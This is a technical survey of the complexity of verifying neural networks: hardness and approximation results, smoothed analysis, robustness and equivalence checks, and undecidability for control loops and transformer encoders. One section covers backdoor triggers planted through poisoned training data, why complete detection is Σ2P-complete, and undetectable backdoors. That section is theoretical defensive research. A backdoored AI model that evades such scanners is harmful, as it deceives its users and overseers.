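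Weng and colleagues also showed that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, achieving this ratio takes roughly 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c between 0 and 1. That hypothesis turned out to be false, but the weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues consider plausible implies a bound of the same form, with a smaller c.

A logarithmic factor is small, since the natural logarithm of a million is less than 14. Later work leads to a much stronger result. The clique networks of Froese and colleagues, described in the previous section, show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network f ever has a positive output. If one of these networks has a positive output, it has one where every input is between 0 and M, the cube of the number of nodes in the graph. We can add an input t and replace the output with max(f(x), t − R), where R is very large. If all inputs start at zero, raising t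 above R always makes the output positive. A much smaller change, of at most M per input, works if and only if the graph has the required clique.

R can be exponentially larger than M and still take few digits to write down. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an exponentially large approximation ratio, whether we measure the total change or the largest single change. This argument needs an enormous constant in the network, but the network of Weng and colleagues contains no large numbers.

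### The largest output

It is NP-hard to approximate a network's largest output over a region within any factor, because an algorithm with a guaranteed ratio would return a positive number exactly when the maximum is positive, and deciding whether the maximum is positive is already NP-hard. Froese and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Froese, Grillo and Skutella, and add the corresponding result for networks with few inputs.

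This result depends heavily on where zero is on the output scale. In the MaxCut networks, the largest output is the size of the graph's largest cut. If we assign nodes to the two groups at random, each edge has a probability of 1/2 of joining different groups, so some cut contains at least half the edges. For a graph with 150 edges, the maximum is between 75 and 150, so we know it within a factor of 2 without any search. If we subtract 100 from the output, the range becomes −25 to 50 and we lose that guarantee. But the network is no harder to verify, because we can also subtract 100 from the limit in the rule.

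Additive errors don't have this problem, but proving that they are hard to avoid takes a stronger fact about 3-SAT, which Johan Håstad published in 2001. For any η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + η of the clauses. This is called *gap 3-SAT*. The fraction can't be lower than 7/8, because a random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. In the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the section on NP-hardness, the best assignment satisfies exactly 7/8 of them.

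Bournez and colleagues carry this gap over to very narrow networks. The final p of their 3-SAT network has a digit 3 for each false clause, but its size is a poor measure of how many clauses are false. If only the first of m clauses is false, p is just 3/4^m. They therefore add layers that read the digits one at a time and count the 3s, so that the output is the number of false clauses. The minimum output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least (1/8 − η)·m in the other case of gap 3-SAT.

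Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the minimum with an error below (1/16 − η)·m. For m = 1,000 clauses, this is about 62 on an output that ranges from 0 to 1,000. Bournez and colleagues prove this bound for networks with three units per layer when the input must be a valid encoding, and extend it to all inputs between 0 and 1 with four units per layer. Negating the output gives the same result for the maximum. The error is meaningful only relative to the output's range, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 also multiplies the gap by 1,000.

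Another option is to build a tolerance into the query by asking whether an output can reach −ε instead of 0. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work for the result that this version is NP-complete. It is still hard for the networks with one hidden layer that encode 3-SAT formulas. Their maximum output is n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it isn't, so no tolerance below 1 makes the question easier.

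Isac and colleagues themselves prove that the tolerant question can replace much more complicated ones. They reduce any specification that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" to the question of whether a single output can be at least 0. The new network is larger by an amount proportional to the length of the specification. For "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0", the new output is −max(0, −a) − max(0, −b), which is at least 0 exactly when both conditions hold. For "not a ≥ 0", they add an input e that must be greater than 0 and at most 1, and the output is −e − a.

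A tolerance on the new output can make a contradictory specification count as satisfiable. For the contradiction "a ≥ 0 and not a ≥ 0", the construction gives −max(0, −a) − max(0, e + a), which equals −e when a = 0. This can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it, so the exact answer is no, while the tolerant answer is yes for every ε > 0. Isac and colleagues note that it would be more intuitive to allow small errors in the values of all units, and they leave the relation between the two definitions to future work. Tolerance is more useful for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because nobody knows whether the exact question is decidable for them.

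The *Lipschitz constant* of a network measures how fast its output can change as the input moves. Approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, because passing an output through one more ReLU makes that output constant exactly when it was never positive. Froese and colleagues also show that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

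### Noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so they might be hard to verify only because of exact coincidences that never occur in practice. This happens with the simplex method for linear programs. Common versions take exponentially many steps on some specially constructed programs, but small random changes to the numbers make those programs easy.

Spielman and Teng (2004) explained this with *smoothed analysis*. An adversary chooses the worst instance they can find, and then we change every number in it slightly at random. The smoothed running time is the average over these random changes, for the adversary's worst choice. If it is polynomial, hard instances are so rare that even an adversary can't reliably produce one.

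Soltanalian proves that exact verification of ReLU networks has no such guarantee, assuming that NP is not contained in *BPP*, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists believe this assumption, which implies P ≠ NP.

The earlier 3-SAT networks aren't suitable for this proof. Their outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas may differ by only 1, while the combined effect of noise in all the weights grows with the network's size. The penalty for leaving an input at 1/2 is also the same however many clauses contain its variable, so one fractional input can repair many false clauses. Soltanalian's network instead applies this penalty in every clause where the variable occurs.

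It has one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. If the literals have the values q1, q2 and q3, the clause adds

(2/3)·[max(0, q1 − 1/2) + max(0, q2 − 1/2) + max(0, q3 − 1/2)] − max(0, (q1 + q2 + q3 − 1)/3)

to the output. When all inputs are 0 or 1, this depends only on how many of the three literals are true:

| True literals | First three ReLUs add | Fourth ReLU subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
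| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Fractional inputs never do better. Let D be the sum of the distances from each of the three literals to the nearer of 0 and 1. The clause's contribution then simplifies to

(min(1, q1 + q2 + q3) − D)/3.

This is never more than 1/3. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 doesn't lower the contribution. If the clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, the maximum. If it is false, it contributes 0, but all three literals were closer to 0, so q1 + q2 + q3 = D and the contribution was at most 0 before rounding. The network's maximum is therefore exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false.

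For the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula, u is 1 and the maximum is 7/3. If we replace the clause (X1 or X2 or X3) with a second copy of one of the others, setting all three variables to false satisfies all eight clauses and the maximum is 8/3. Both networks have 32 ReLUs.

Soltanalian then applies gap 3-SAT. If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum output is m/3, or 20m/60. If no assignment satisfies more than 9/10 of the clauses, the maximum output is at most 18m/60. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 19m/60, which leaves a margin of at least m/60 in both cases.

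Each coefficient gets independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Before the noise, all coefficients are between −1 and 1. Afterwards, the model rounds them to a fixed number of binary digits and limits them to between −2 and 2. The network has at most 14m + 4 coefficients, and changing one moves the output by at most twice the change, anywhere in the input box. Adding up these limits gives an average total movement of at most about 0.009m, compared with a margin of about 0.017m.

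The total consists of many independent parts, so it is rarely far above its average. Soltanalian shows that the answer to the query stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For m = 64 clauses, this is more than 99.96 percent, and one can make any smaller formula large enough by combining copies of it that use separate variables.

Suppose a sound and complete verifier had polynomial smoothed running time at this noise level. We could then solve gap 3-SAT by building the network, adding the noise, and running the verifier for up to 100 times its average time. This would fail if the noise changed the answer (probability at most e^−8), if the verifier ran out of time (at most 1/100), or if approximating Gaussian noise on a computer changed the result (at most 1/100). The total failure probability is far below 1/3, so an NP-hard problem would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm,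 and NP would be contained in BPP.

Numerical experiments illustrate why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian summed the outputs of up to 128 independently perturbed copies of the eight-clause networks. At a noise level of 0.042, the answer stayed the same about 70 percent of the time with a single copy and 99 percent of the time with 128. At 0.063, a systematic bias in the noisy maxima kept the figure for the summed outputs from approaching 100 percent.

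In a second experiment, only one of the copies had the unsatisfiable formula, so the margin stayed constant. The noise level at which Soltanalian's bound guaranteed the answer in half of the trials fell from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.0000085 for 128 copies. When every copy had the unsatisfiable formula, this level stayed at about 0.0011. These experiments don't measure how hard the networks are to verify. The combined networks are easy to verify because one can check each copy separately.

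The theorem applies to networks designed by an adversary, not to trained networks. It also leaves open whether much larger noise would make verification easy, although that much noise could change what the network does. It does rule out exact weights as the only reason that hard networks are hard to verify.

### Bounds for particular networks

To verify one network, we only need a bound on the right side of the rule's limit, not an algorithm with a guaranteed approximation ratio. For example, if every clause in Soltanalian's networks has three different variables, the maximum is always between 7m/24 and m/3, because some assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses and no clause contributes more than 1/3. Adding up the largest contribution of each clause proves any rule with a limit of m/3 or more. If the limit is below 7m/24, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an assignment that breaks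 the rule. Only limits between these two values, which differ by a factor of 8/7, can be hard.

A method can also return bounds that are always correct but come with no guarantee of how close they are to the exact value. Weng and colleagues present two such methods alongside their hardness proof. On small networks, their lower bounds on the smallest harmful change were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact values from the solver of Katz and colleagues, and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. The methods handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

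The hardness theorem is consistent with this, since it implies only that any fast method of this kind must give loose bounds on some networks. Bounds can also be loose on trained networks. For a seven-layer image classifier, Weng and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.86 in the l1 norm, while the best attack needed a change of 22.2. The smallest change that fools the classifier lies somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of 26.

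## Which properties are harder to check than one input-output rule?

A property is probably harder to check than a single input-output rule if it combines "there is" with "for all", lets the network's weights vary, or requires counting the inputs that break a rule. Robustness, fairness and the equivalence of two networks are no harder, because ordinary reachability queries can express them. All of these problems are still decidable.

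The order of "there is" and "for all" affects how hard it is to decide formulas of linear real arithmetic, the logical language that Bollig used for questions about networks. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty depends on how often a formula switches between the two. Deciding formulas with only "there is" is NP-complete, and deciding formulas with only "for all" is coNP-complete. Deciding formulas of the form "there is ... such that for all ..." is complete for a class called *Σ2P*, which contains the problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that can be checked by solving a coNP problem. The reverse order, "for all ... there is ...", gives the class *Π2P*. Each further switch gives another class, and together these classes form the *polynomial hierarchy*.

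*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) applies this theorem to ReLU networks. The inputs determine the values of the hidden units, so these values add no switches to a network's formula.

### Claims about all inputs or all pairs of inputs

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that the following properties are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, with distances measured by the largest change in any coordinate:

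- **Robustness around one point:** every input within ε of a given input x gets the same label as x. In another version, its output must stay within δ of N(x).
- **Global robustness:** any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other.
- **Equivalence:** two networks give the same output on every input.

For robustness around one point, x is known, so we can compute N(x) and compare the outputs for nearby inputs with it. Global robustness compares the outputs for two unknown inputs, so we use two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input x′, and treat them as a single network with twice as many inputs. Linear inequalities can then require x and x′ to be within ε of each other, and the unsafe region contains the output pairs that differ by more than δ. With m outputs, this takes 2m queries, one for each output and sign of the difference.

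For example, the three-input network g(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3| equals twice the difference between its largest and smallest inputs. If no input moves by more than 0.1, this difference changes by at most 0.2, so g changes by at most 0.4. The network is therefore globally robust for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4. It isn't robust for the same ε and any smaller δ, because moving the input from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) raises g from 0 to 0.4.

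To check equivalence, we feed the same input to both networks, subtract their outputs, and ask whether any difference can be positive or negative. The network

2·[max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x3) + max(0, x3 − x1)]

passes this check against g, so three ReLUs can replace the original six. Allowing a small difference between the networks doesn't make the problem easier. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that it is NP-complete to find an input on which two networks differ by more than a given tolerance, or on which their top labels differ.

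The 2026 paper by Wurm adds several security properties that are also coNP-complete:

- **Non-interference:** changing the secret inputs never changes the output.
- **Monotonicity:** raising a chosen input never lowers an output.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** changing a protected attribute, such as gender, never changes the label.
- **Inversion:** any two inputs with outputs in a given region are close together, so that such an output nearly reveals the input.

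Wurm considers exact non-interference too strict for trained networks and suggests comparing the sets of outputs that two groups of inputs produce. Each output from one group must be close to some output from the other. This is a "for all ... there is ..." property, so it is in Π2P and may be harder to check. But we can relax non-interference by letting the secret inputs change the output by at most δ. That version still only compares pairs of runs, so it stays in coNP.

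### Is there a trigger that works on every input?

A backdoor makes a network give a chosen label to any input that carries a *trigger*, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of an image. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data. In Wurm's version of the problem, we are given the input variables that form the trigger, the finitely many values each may take, and the label the attacker wants. The problem is to decide whether some choice of trigger values produces that label for all values of the other input variables. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ2P-complete.

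The proof uses a network that counts the true clauses of a formula. An example is (not U or V) and (not U or not V), which has only two literals per clause to keep it short. The first output is the number of true clauses, and the second is always 1.5. The patch is the input for U, which must be 0 or 1.

If U = 1, no value of V makes both clauses true, so the first output is at most 1 and the network always gives the second label. Setting U = 1 is therefore a trigger for the second label. If U = 0, both clauses are true and the network always gives the first label. In general, a trigger is a choice of truth values for some variables that leaves no solution for the others. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard Σ2P-complete problem.

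Fractional values of V don't matter, because rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the network's count. But a fractional trigger would break the proof, because at U = 1/2 both U and "not U" count as false in this network. Nobody knows whether the problem is still Σ2P-complete when triggers can take any real value. Wurm suggests that fractional trigger values may explain why gradient-descent searches sometimes report triggers that nobody planted, but the paper doesn't test this on real networks.

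The definition is also stricter than an attacker needs, since it excludes a backdoor that works on only 99 percent of inputs. It covers accidental triggers as well as planted ones.

### Why not just call a verifier many times?

One safety query can check whether a proposed trigger works, so we could try them all. A 3 by 3 patch of black-or-white pixels has only 512 possible triggers, but a 5 by 5 patch has about 34 million, and a 3 by 3 patch with 256 shades of grey has about 5 × 10^21.

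A cleverer method might choose each query based on the earlier answers and need far fewer queries. If a polynomial number of queries, with polynomial-time work between them, were always enough, the trigger problem would be in *P^NP*, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it gets immediate answers to NP questions. Since the trigger problem is Σ2P-complete, all of Σ2P would be in this class. So would Π2P, because an algorithm can swap its final yes and no. Further switches between "there is" and "for all" would then add no computational power, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P^NP. Most complexity theorists expect that it doesn't collapse, so Wurm concludes that no complete backdoor scanner can work this way.

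This argument concerns the worst case, and it requires the patch to grow with the network, because a fixed patch with a fixed set of values has a constant number of possible triggers. The argument also depends on P differing from NP. If they were equal, checking a trigger would take polynomial time, so finding one would be in NP and would also take polynomial time.

Wurm contrasts this result with a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who showed how, under standard cryptographic assumptions, to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Their result is about networks that an attacker has disguised, while Σ2P-completeness is about the hardest instances of the general problem.

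Several other properties have two kinds of quantifier, but nobody has proved that they are complete for their class, so they may turn out to be easier:

- Whether every input has a small change that flips its label is in Π2P.
- Whether changing a few weights can repair a network is in Σ2P, if the new weights must come from a finite grid.
- Whether a network is as small as possible is in Π2P, if the weights of the smaller networks have a limited number of digits. The six-ReLU version of g fails this test.

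*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) proves that a related design problem is Σ2P-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given collection of weights can form a network whose output stays within a given distance of a target ReLU network's output on all inputs between 0 and 1.

### What if the weights can change?

Memory faults and imprecise analogue hardware can alter a network's weights. Wurm asks whether there are weights within given intervals, and an input in a given region, that together produce an unsafe output. A weight multiplies the value that passes through it, so when both are unknown, the formula is no longer linear. The problem therefore may not be in NP, even though it only uses "there is".

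Suppose a network without ReLUs multiplies the input 1 by the same stored weight w in two successive layers, so its output is w². If w can be anything between 1 and 2, this network has the same problem as the squaring units from the section on decidability, because its output equals 2 only when w = √2.

Wurm proves that the problem is complete for *∃R*, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and is probably larger. The proof represents the unknowns as weights. To enforce a·b = 1, it multiplies both a and the constant input 1 by the same additional weight q. The query then requires q·a = 1 and q = b.

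The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, where an ordinary reachability query is a single linear program. It also holds if the weight intervals become narrower as the network grows, so tighter manufacturing tolerances don't remove the difficulty. For ReLU networks, proving safety for all allowed weights is complete for *∀R*, which is ∃R with yes and no answers exchanged.

We therefore can't just add the weights as variables to the mixed-integer linear programs that some verifiers use. No such encoding of polynomial size exists unless NP equals ∃R. The noise that Soltanalian studied is different because it is added before the query, and the weights are then fixed.

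The proof requires a network that stores some weights once and uses them twice, as convolutional networks do. The complexity is unknown when each weight is used only once and varies independently, or when only one weight is faulty.

### How many inputs break the rule?

One counterexample doesn't show whether a failure is rare or common. The corresponding counting problems belong to the class *#P*, where the task is to count the certificates that pass a polynomial-time check rather than decide whether one exists. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to such counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the trigger problem, so counting is at least as hard as any of them.

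Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs that violate a rule is #P-complete when the inputs come from a finite grid. In the proof, they assume that every input is 0 or 1 and use the gadgets of Katz and colleagues to match each solution of a 3-SAT formula with one violation. On a finer grid, inputs such as 1/2 would add violations that match no solution. The network with one hidden layer from the section on NP-hardness has no such extra violations, because it reaches its target only at solutions.

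Counting is also hard for narrow networks. Bournez and colleagues prove that counting the zeros of a network with three units per layer is #P-complete if only valid encodings count as inputs. It is open whether this extends to all inputs between 0 and 1. With real-valued inputs, the number of violations is usually infinite, so one computes the volume of the unsafe region instead. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that computing this volume exactly is also #P-hard, and extends the result to recurrent networks, which apply the same layers at each step of a sequence.

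The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues runs a verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for a violation and once to look for a safe input. If it finds both, it cuts the box in half and repeats. This took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. With five inputs and as many ReLUs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

They also tested an approximate method on the aircraft networks. The rule they used concerns distant, slower intruders, and 34 of the 45 networks break it. For one of these networks, an existing verifier found a counterexample in about 8 seconds, while the exact count again ran out of time after 24 hours. The approximate method took four hours to establish, with at least 99 percent confidence, that between 2.35 and 5.22 percent of the inputs break the rule.

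Simple random sampling can do as well here. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the percentage of inputs that violate the property to within one percentage point, with 99 percent confidence, regardless of network size. But sampling will almost certainly miss very rare violations.

### Finite-width arithmetic

Rounding alone doesn't make verification harder in this sense. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that with linear rules, the problem remains NP-complete when the network uses fixed-point or floating-point numbers. It becomes complete for *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, if the rules are bit-vector formulas and the query specifies the number of bits per value separately. Bit-vector formulas apply "and", "or" and "not"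 to individual bits. (For floating-point numbers, the exponent must have a constant number of bits.) A width of one million bits takes only seven digits to write down, so an input can be exponentially longer than the query. The specification language matters because, Alsmann and colleagues argue, linear rules that have a witness always have a short one, whereas bit-vector formulas can rule out every short witness. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which first proved PSPACE-hardness, concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the specification language. If the network's weights are already stored at the given width, such as 32 bits, verification is only NP-complete even with bit-vector rules.

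### The properties compared

| Property | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Some input breaks a linear rule | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| Robustness around one point, global robustness, equivalence | coNP-complete | Wurm, 2024 |
| Non-interference, monotonicity, counterfactual fairness, inversion | coNP-complete | Wurm, 2026 |
| Some trigger from a finite set works on every input | Σ2P-complete | Wurm, 2026 |
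| Some allowed weights and some input give an unsafe output | ∃R-complete | Wurm, 2026 |
| All allowed weights are safe on all inputs | ∀R-complete | Wurm, 2026 |
| Number of violations on a finite grid | #P-complete | Marzari and colleagues |
| Number of zeros among valid encodings, width 3 | #P-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Some input breaks a bit-vector rule, with the bit width given separately | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |

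## When does network verification become undecidable again?

Network verification becomes undecidable when nothing limits how many steps a computation can take. This happens if a ReLU network runs in a loop, or if a recurrent network or a transformer can read inputs of any length. Limiting the number of steps, the input length or the numerical precision makes the problem decidable again. For networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid, nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable.

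Checking activation patterns works because each ReLU runs a fixed number of times, so there are finitely many patterns, and each pattern gives a linear program. An unbounded loop can produce infinitely many patterns, and networks with smooth units don't reduce to linear programs.

### A program as a network in a loop

A network that controls a machine runs in a loop. It reads the machine's state and chooses an action, the machine moves to a new state, and the network reads again. The aircraft rules from the first section concern one piece of advice at a time, so proving them doesn't show that two aircraft will avoid each other over a whole encounter.

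Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can always decide whether a loop with a ReLU controller ever reaches a given set of bad states. A complicated *plant*, the system being controlled, can make this problem undecidable even without a controller, but the plant in their proof only takes the controller's output as its new state.

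The proof uses *two-counter machines*. These are programs with two whole-number counters and instructions that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is 0), or jump to another line if it is 0. Marvin Minsky showed that the halting problem is undecidable even for these programs. Here is a small one:

```
0: add 1 to A
1: if B = 0, go to line 0
2: stop
```

Its state consists of the current line p and the counters A and B. A ReLU network can carry out one step as follows:

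- a0 = max(0, 1 − |p|), which is 1 on line 0 and 0 on the other lines
- a1 = max(0, 1 − |p − 1|), which is 1 on line 1 and 0 on the other lines
- new A = A + a0
- new B = B
- new p = p + a0 + a1 − 2·max(0, a1 − B)

From (p, A, B) = (0, 0, 0), the loop goes to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on. On line 1, the last term is −2 if B is 0, which returns p to 0. If B is positive, the term is 0 and p becomes 2. The program stops exactly when p reaches 2, which never happens here because B stays at 0. An algorithm that could decide, for every such loop, whether the program stops would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines.

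Schilling and Zimmermann's construction needs three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state. One hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs. Each round of the loop then computes one layer of the original network, and a 1 that moves through seven positions marks the rounds that complete a full step.

For many plants, the problem is at least *semi-decidable*, meaning that an algorithm eventually detects every unsafe controller but may run forever on a safe one. With one starting state, we can run the loop and see whether it reaches a bad state. With infinitely many, Schilling and Zimmermann use a Büchi automaton, the kind of machine Bollig used for linear real arithmetic, to relate every starting state to the state after k rounds. They check whether it connects the starting region to the bad states, then increase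 k. This works for any plant that a Büchi automaton can describe, including plants that switch between several linear rules, such as models of adaptive cruise control.

### Limiting the size of the numbers doesn't help

The counters in this proof can grow forever, but Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a loop can be undecidable even if all its numbers stay within a fixed range. Their networks have four units per layer and turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones. For every Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with an unlimited tape, they construct a network that simulates the machine when applied repeatedly.

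The first number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position. The second stores the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape. The third holds intermediate results, and the fourth is used to check for errors. As in the proof for one-input networks, the tape consists of the base-4 digits 1 and 3, but here the sequence of digits is infinite.

For example, if we ignore the digits for the internal state, the left part might be 0.111... in base 4, which is 1/3, and the right part might be 0.3111..., which is 5/6. If the machine leaves the 3 unchanged and moves right, the 3 moves from the front of the right part to the front of the left part. The left number becomes (3 + 1/3)/4 = 5/6, and the right number becomes 4·(5/6) − 3 = 1/3.

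The simulation has to be exact because each shift multiplies one of the numbers by 4, so an error of ε can grow to 4^k·ε after k shifts. A network that only approximates the machine's steps would eventually go wrong, however small its errors were.

The fourth number is necessary because, as with one-input networks, the starting region also contains points that aren't valid encodings, and the network might carry one of them into the target region by accident. The network can't turn these points into valid tapes first, since every continuous function from an interval to the set of valid tapes is constant. It detects them instead. Before each step, it multiplies a tape number by 4 to get u and computes

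max(0, 1 − u) + max(0, 1/2 − |u − 5/2|).

For u between 0 and 4, this is zero only if u lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, so the leading digit is 1 or 3. The fourth number becomes the larger of its old value and any new error, so it can never decrease. The target region requires it to be 0.

Bournez and colleagues give two example starting values for the left part of the tape. The value 1/3 has only 1s as base-4 digits and never causes an error. The value 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, so u is 1/2 and the error is 1/2. The fourth number is then at least 1/2 from the first step on, so this run can't reach the target. The network never checks digits that the machine doesn't read, but these don't affect the run.

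The network checks one digit per step, so its size doesn't depend on how long the machine runs. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape. If the network simulates one of these, reachability is undecidable for that single fixed network, even if only the starting point varies between queries.

### What a step limit changes

Whether the loop can reach the target within T steps is decidable, but the complexity depends on how we write T. In *unary* we write one stroke per step, so a limit of a million steps takes a million strokes, whereas in *binary* it takes only 20 digits.

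Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete when the limit T is written in unary. We can then unwind the loop into an ordinary network with T copies of the original, which is only polynomially larger than the query. When T is written in binary, the unwound network can be exponentially larger, and the problem is complete for *NEXP*, the counterpart of NP in which certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Both results hold for networks of width 4, even if the starting and target regions are boxes.

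No polynomial-time algorithm can solve the binary version, even if P = NP, because the problem is NEXP-complete and NEXP is provably larger than NP. Checking a million steps is still the same task in either notation. The complexity differs only because binary shortens the description, and we measure running time against the description's length.

Approximation doesn't help here either. Estimating the loop's lowest reachable output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard when the limit is written in unary, NEXP-hard when it is written in binary, and undecidable when there is no limit. An error of almost 1/4 is large, since these outputs lie between 0 and 1.

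A step limit is often reasonable for a controller. An encounter between two aircraft, for example, lasts only a few minutes. If there is a step limit and the plant follows piecewise linear rules, we can answer the query with the methods for ordinary networks. But every step adds another copy of the controller to the query, so a controller with 300 ReLUs that runs for 50 steps produces a query with 15,000 ReLUs, not counting the plant.

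Rounding also makes reachability decidable, because a loop over four 32-bit numbers has only 2^128 possible states and must eventually repeat one. As with programs on a computer with finite memory, there are usually too many states for this to help in practice.

A third possibility is to restrict the network itself. The simulation works by stretching distances by a factor of 4, and Bournez and colleagues expect loops that never stretch distances to be easier to verify, but they haven't proved this. But if each step at least halves the distance between any two states, all runs approach the same point. Checking a finite number of steps is then enough, unless that point lies exactly on the edge of the target region.

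### Inputs of any length

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item. Bollig covers the *emptiness problem* for these networks, the problem of deciding whether a network accepts any sequence at all. It is undecidable for the same reason as for controllers. A recurrent network can run one round of a loop for each item, whatever the item is, so if sequences can be any length, the loop can run for any number of rounds. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already shown in 1991 that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. If we fix the length of the sequence, we can unwind a recurrent ReLU network into a feedforward one, and verification is decidable again.

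Verifying transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be undecidable even though they have a fixed number of layers and need no loop to read a text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether any text makes a given encoder return 1. *Encoders* are transformers that read a whole text and return a verdict, such as whether it is spam. They use *attention*, which, for each position in the text, scores every position and combines their values with weights that depend on the scores.

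In the proof, the text is a complete record of a computation, and the encoder only checks it. The record is a tiling made from finitely many kinds of tile, with rules about which kinds may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. The text lists a triangle of tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The question is whether some triangle, of any size, follows the rules and has the required first and last tiles. This is undecidable because the rows can represent a Turing machine's tape at successive moments.

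The encoder has four layers. The first two compute the row and column of each tile from its position in the text, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth collects the results. If we count rows and positions from 0, a tile at position k in row i has its neighbour in the next row at position k + i + 1. For example, position 4 is in row 2, so its tile must match the one at position 7. The encoder can look up exactly that position because it uses *hardmax*, a form of attention in which only the positions with the highest score count.

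These numbers grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so the number of bits needed to store them grows only logarithmically. The problem therefore stays undecidable even for transformers with this limited precision. A limit on the length of the text makes it decidable, with the same complexity as a step limit for loops:

| Limit on steps or text length | ReLU network of width 4 in a loop | Transformer encoder with hardmax |
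|---|---|---|
| Unary limit | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Binary limit | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable | undecidable |

Sälzer and colleagues also show that the problem is decidable if the encoder uses a fixed number of bits for texts of every length. Such an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long text must contain a passage that we can delete without changing whether the encoder accepts the text. An encoder that accepts at least one text therefore accepts one of at most exponential length. The problem is in NEXP if the positional encoding repeats at regular intervals, as is common in practice, and it is NEXP-hard if the positional encoding can be arbitrary.

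Real transformers use a fixed number of bits and can read only a limited amount of text, so questions about them are decidable by checking every possible text. This is impractical, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. The proofs of undecidability and hardness depend on hardmax, but most transformers use *softmax*, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open.

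Generating text brings back the loop, because a language model adds one token and then runs again on the longer text. Sälzer and colleagues exclude transformers with a separate part for generating output. They point to a proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues that such transformers can simulate any Turing machine, which makes almost every verification question about them undecidable. Limiting the number of generated tokens removes this source of undecidability. But William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers become more powerful as they take more reasoning steps before answering, and Bournez and colleagues compare their own results with this proof.

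### Smooth units and Tarski's problem

The sigmoid, σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z), and the similar function tanh are curved, so no finite set of linear pieces describes them exactly. We can still write a network with such units as a formula, because y = σ(z) is equivalent to y·(1 + e^z) = e^z, but the formula then contains multiplication and exponentials.

Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers written with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. The question is still open. If such an algorithm exists, it can verify networks with sigmoid and tanh units exactly. It could also handle softmax, which divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials.

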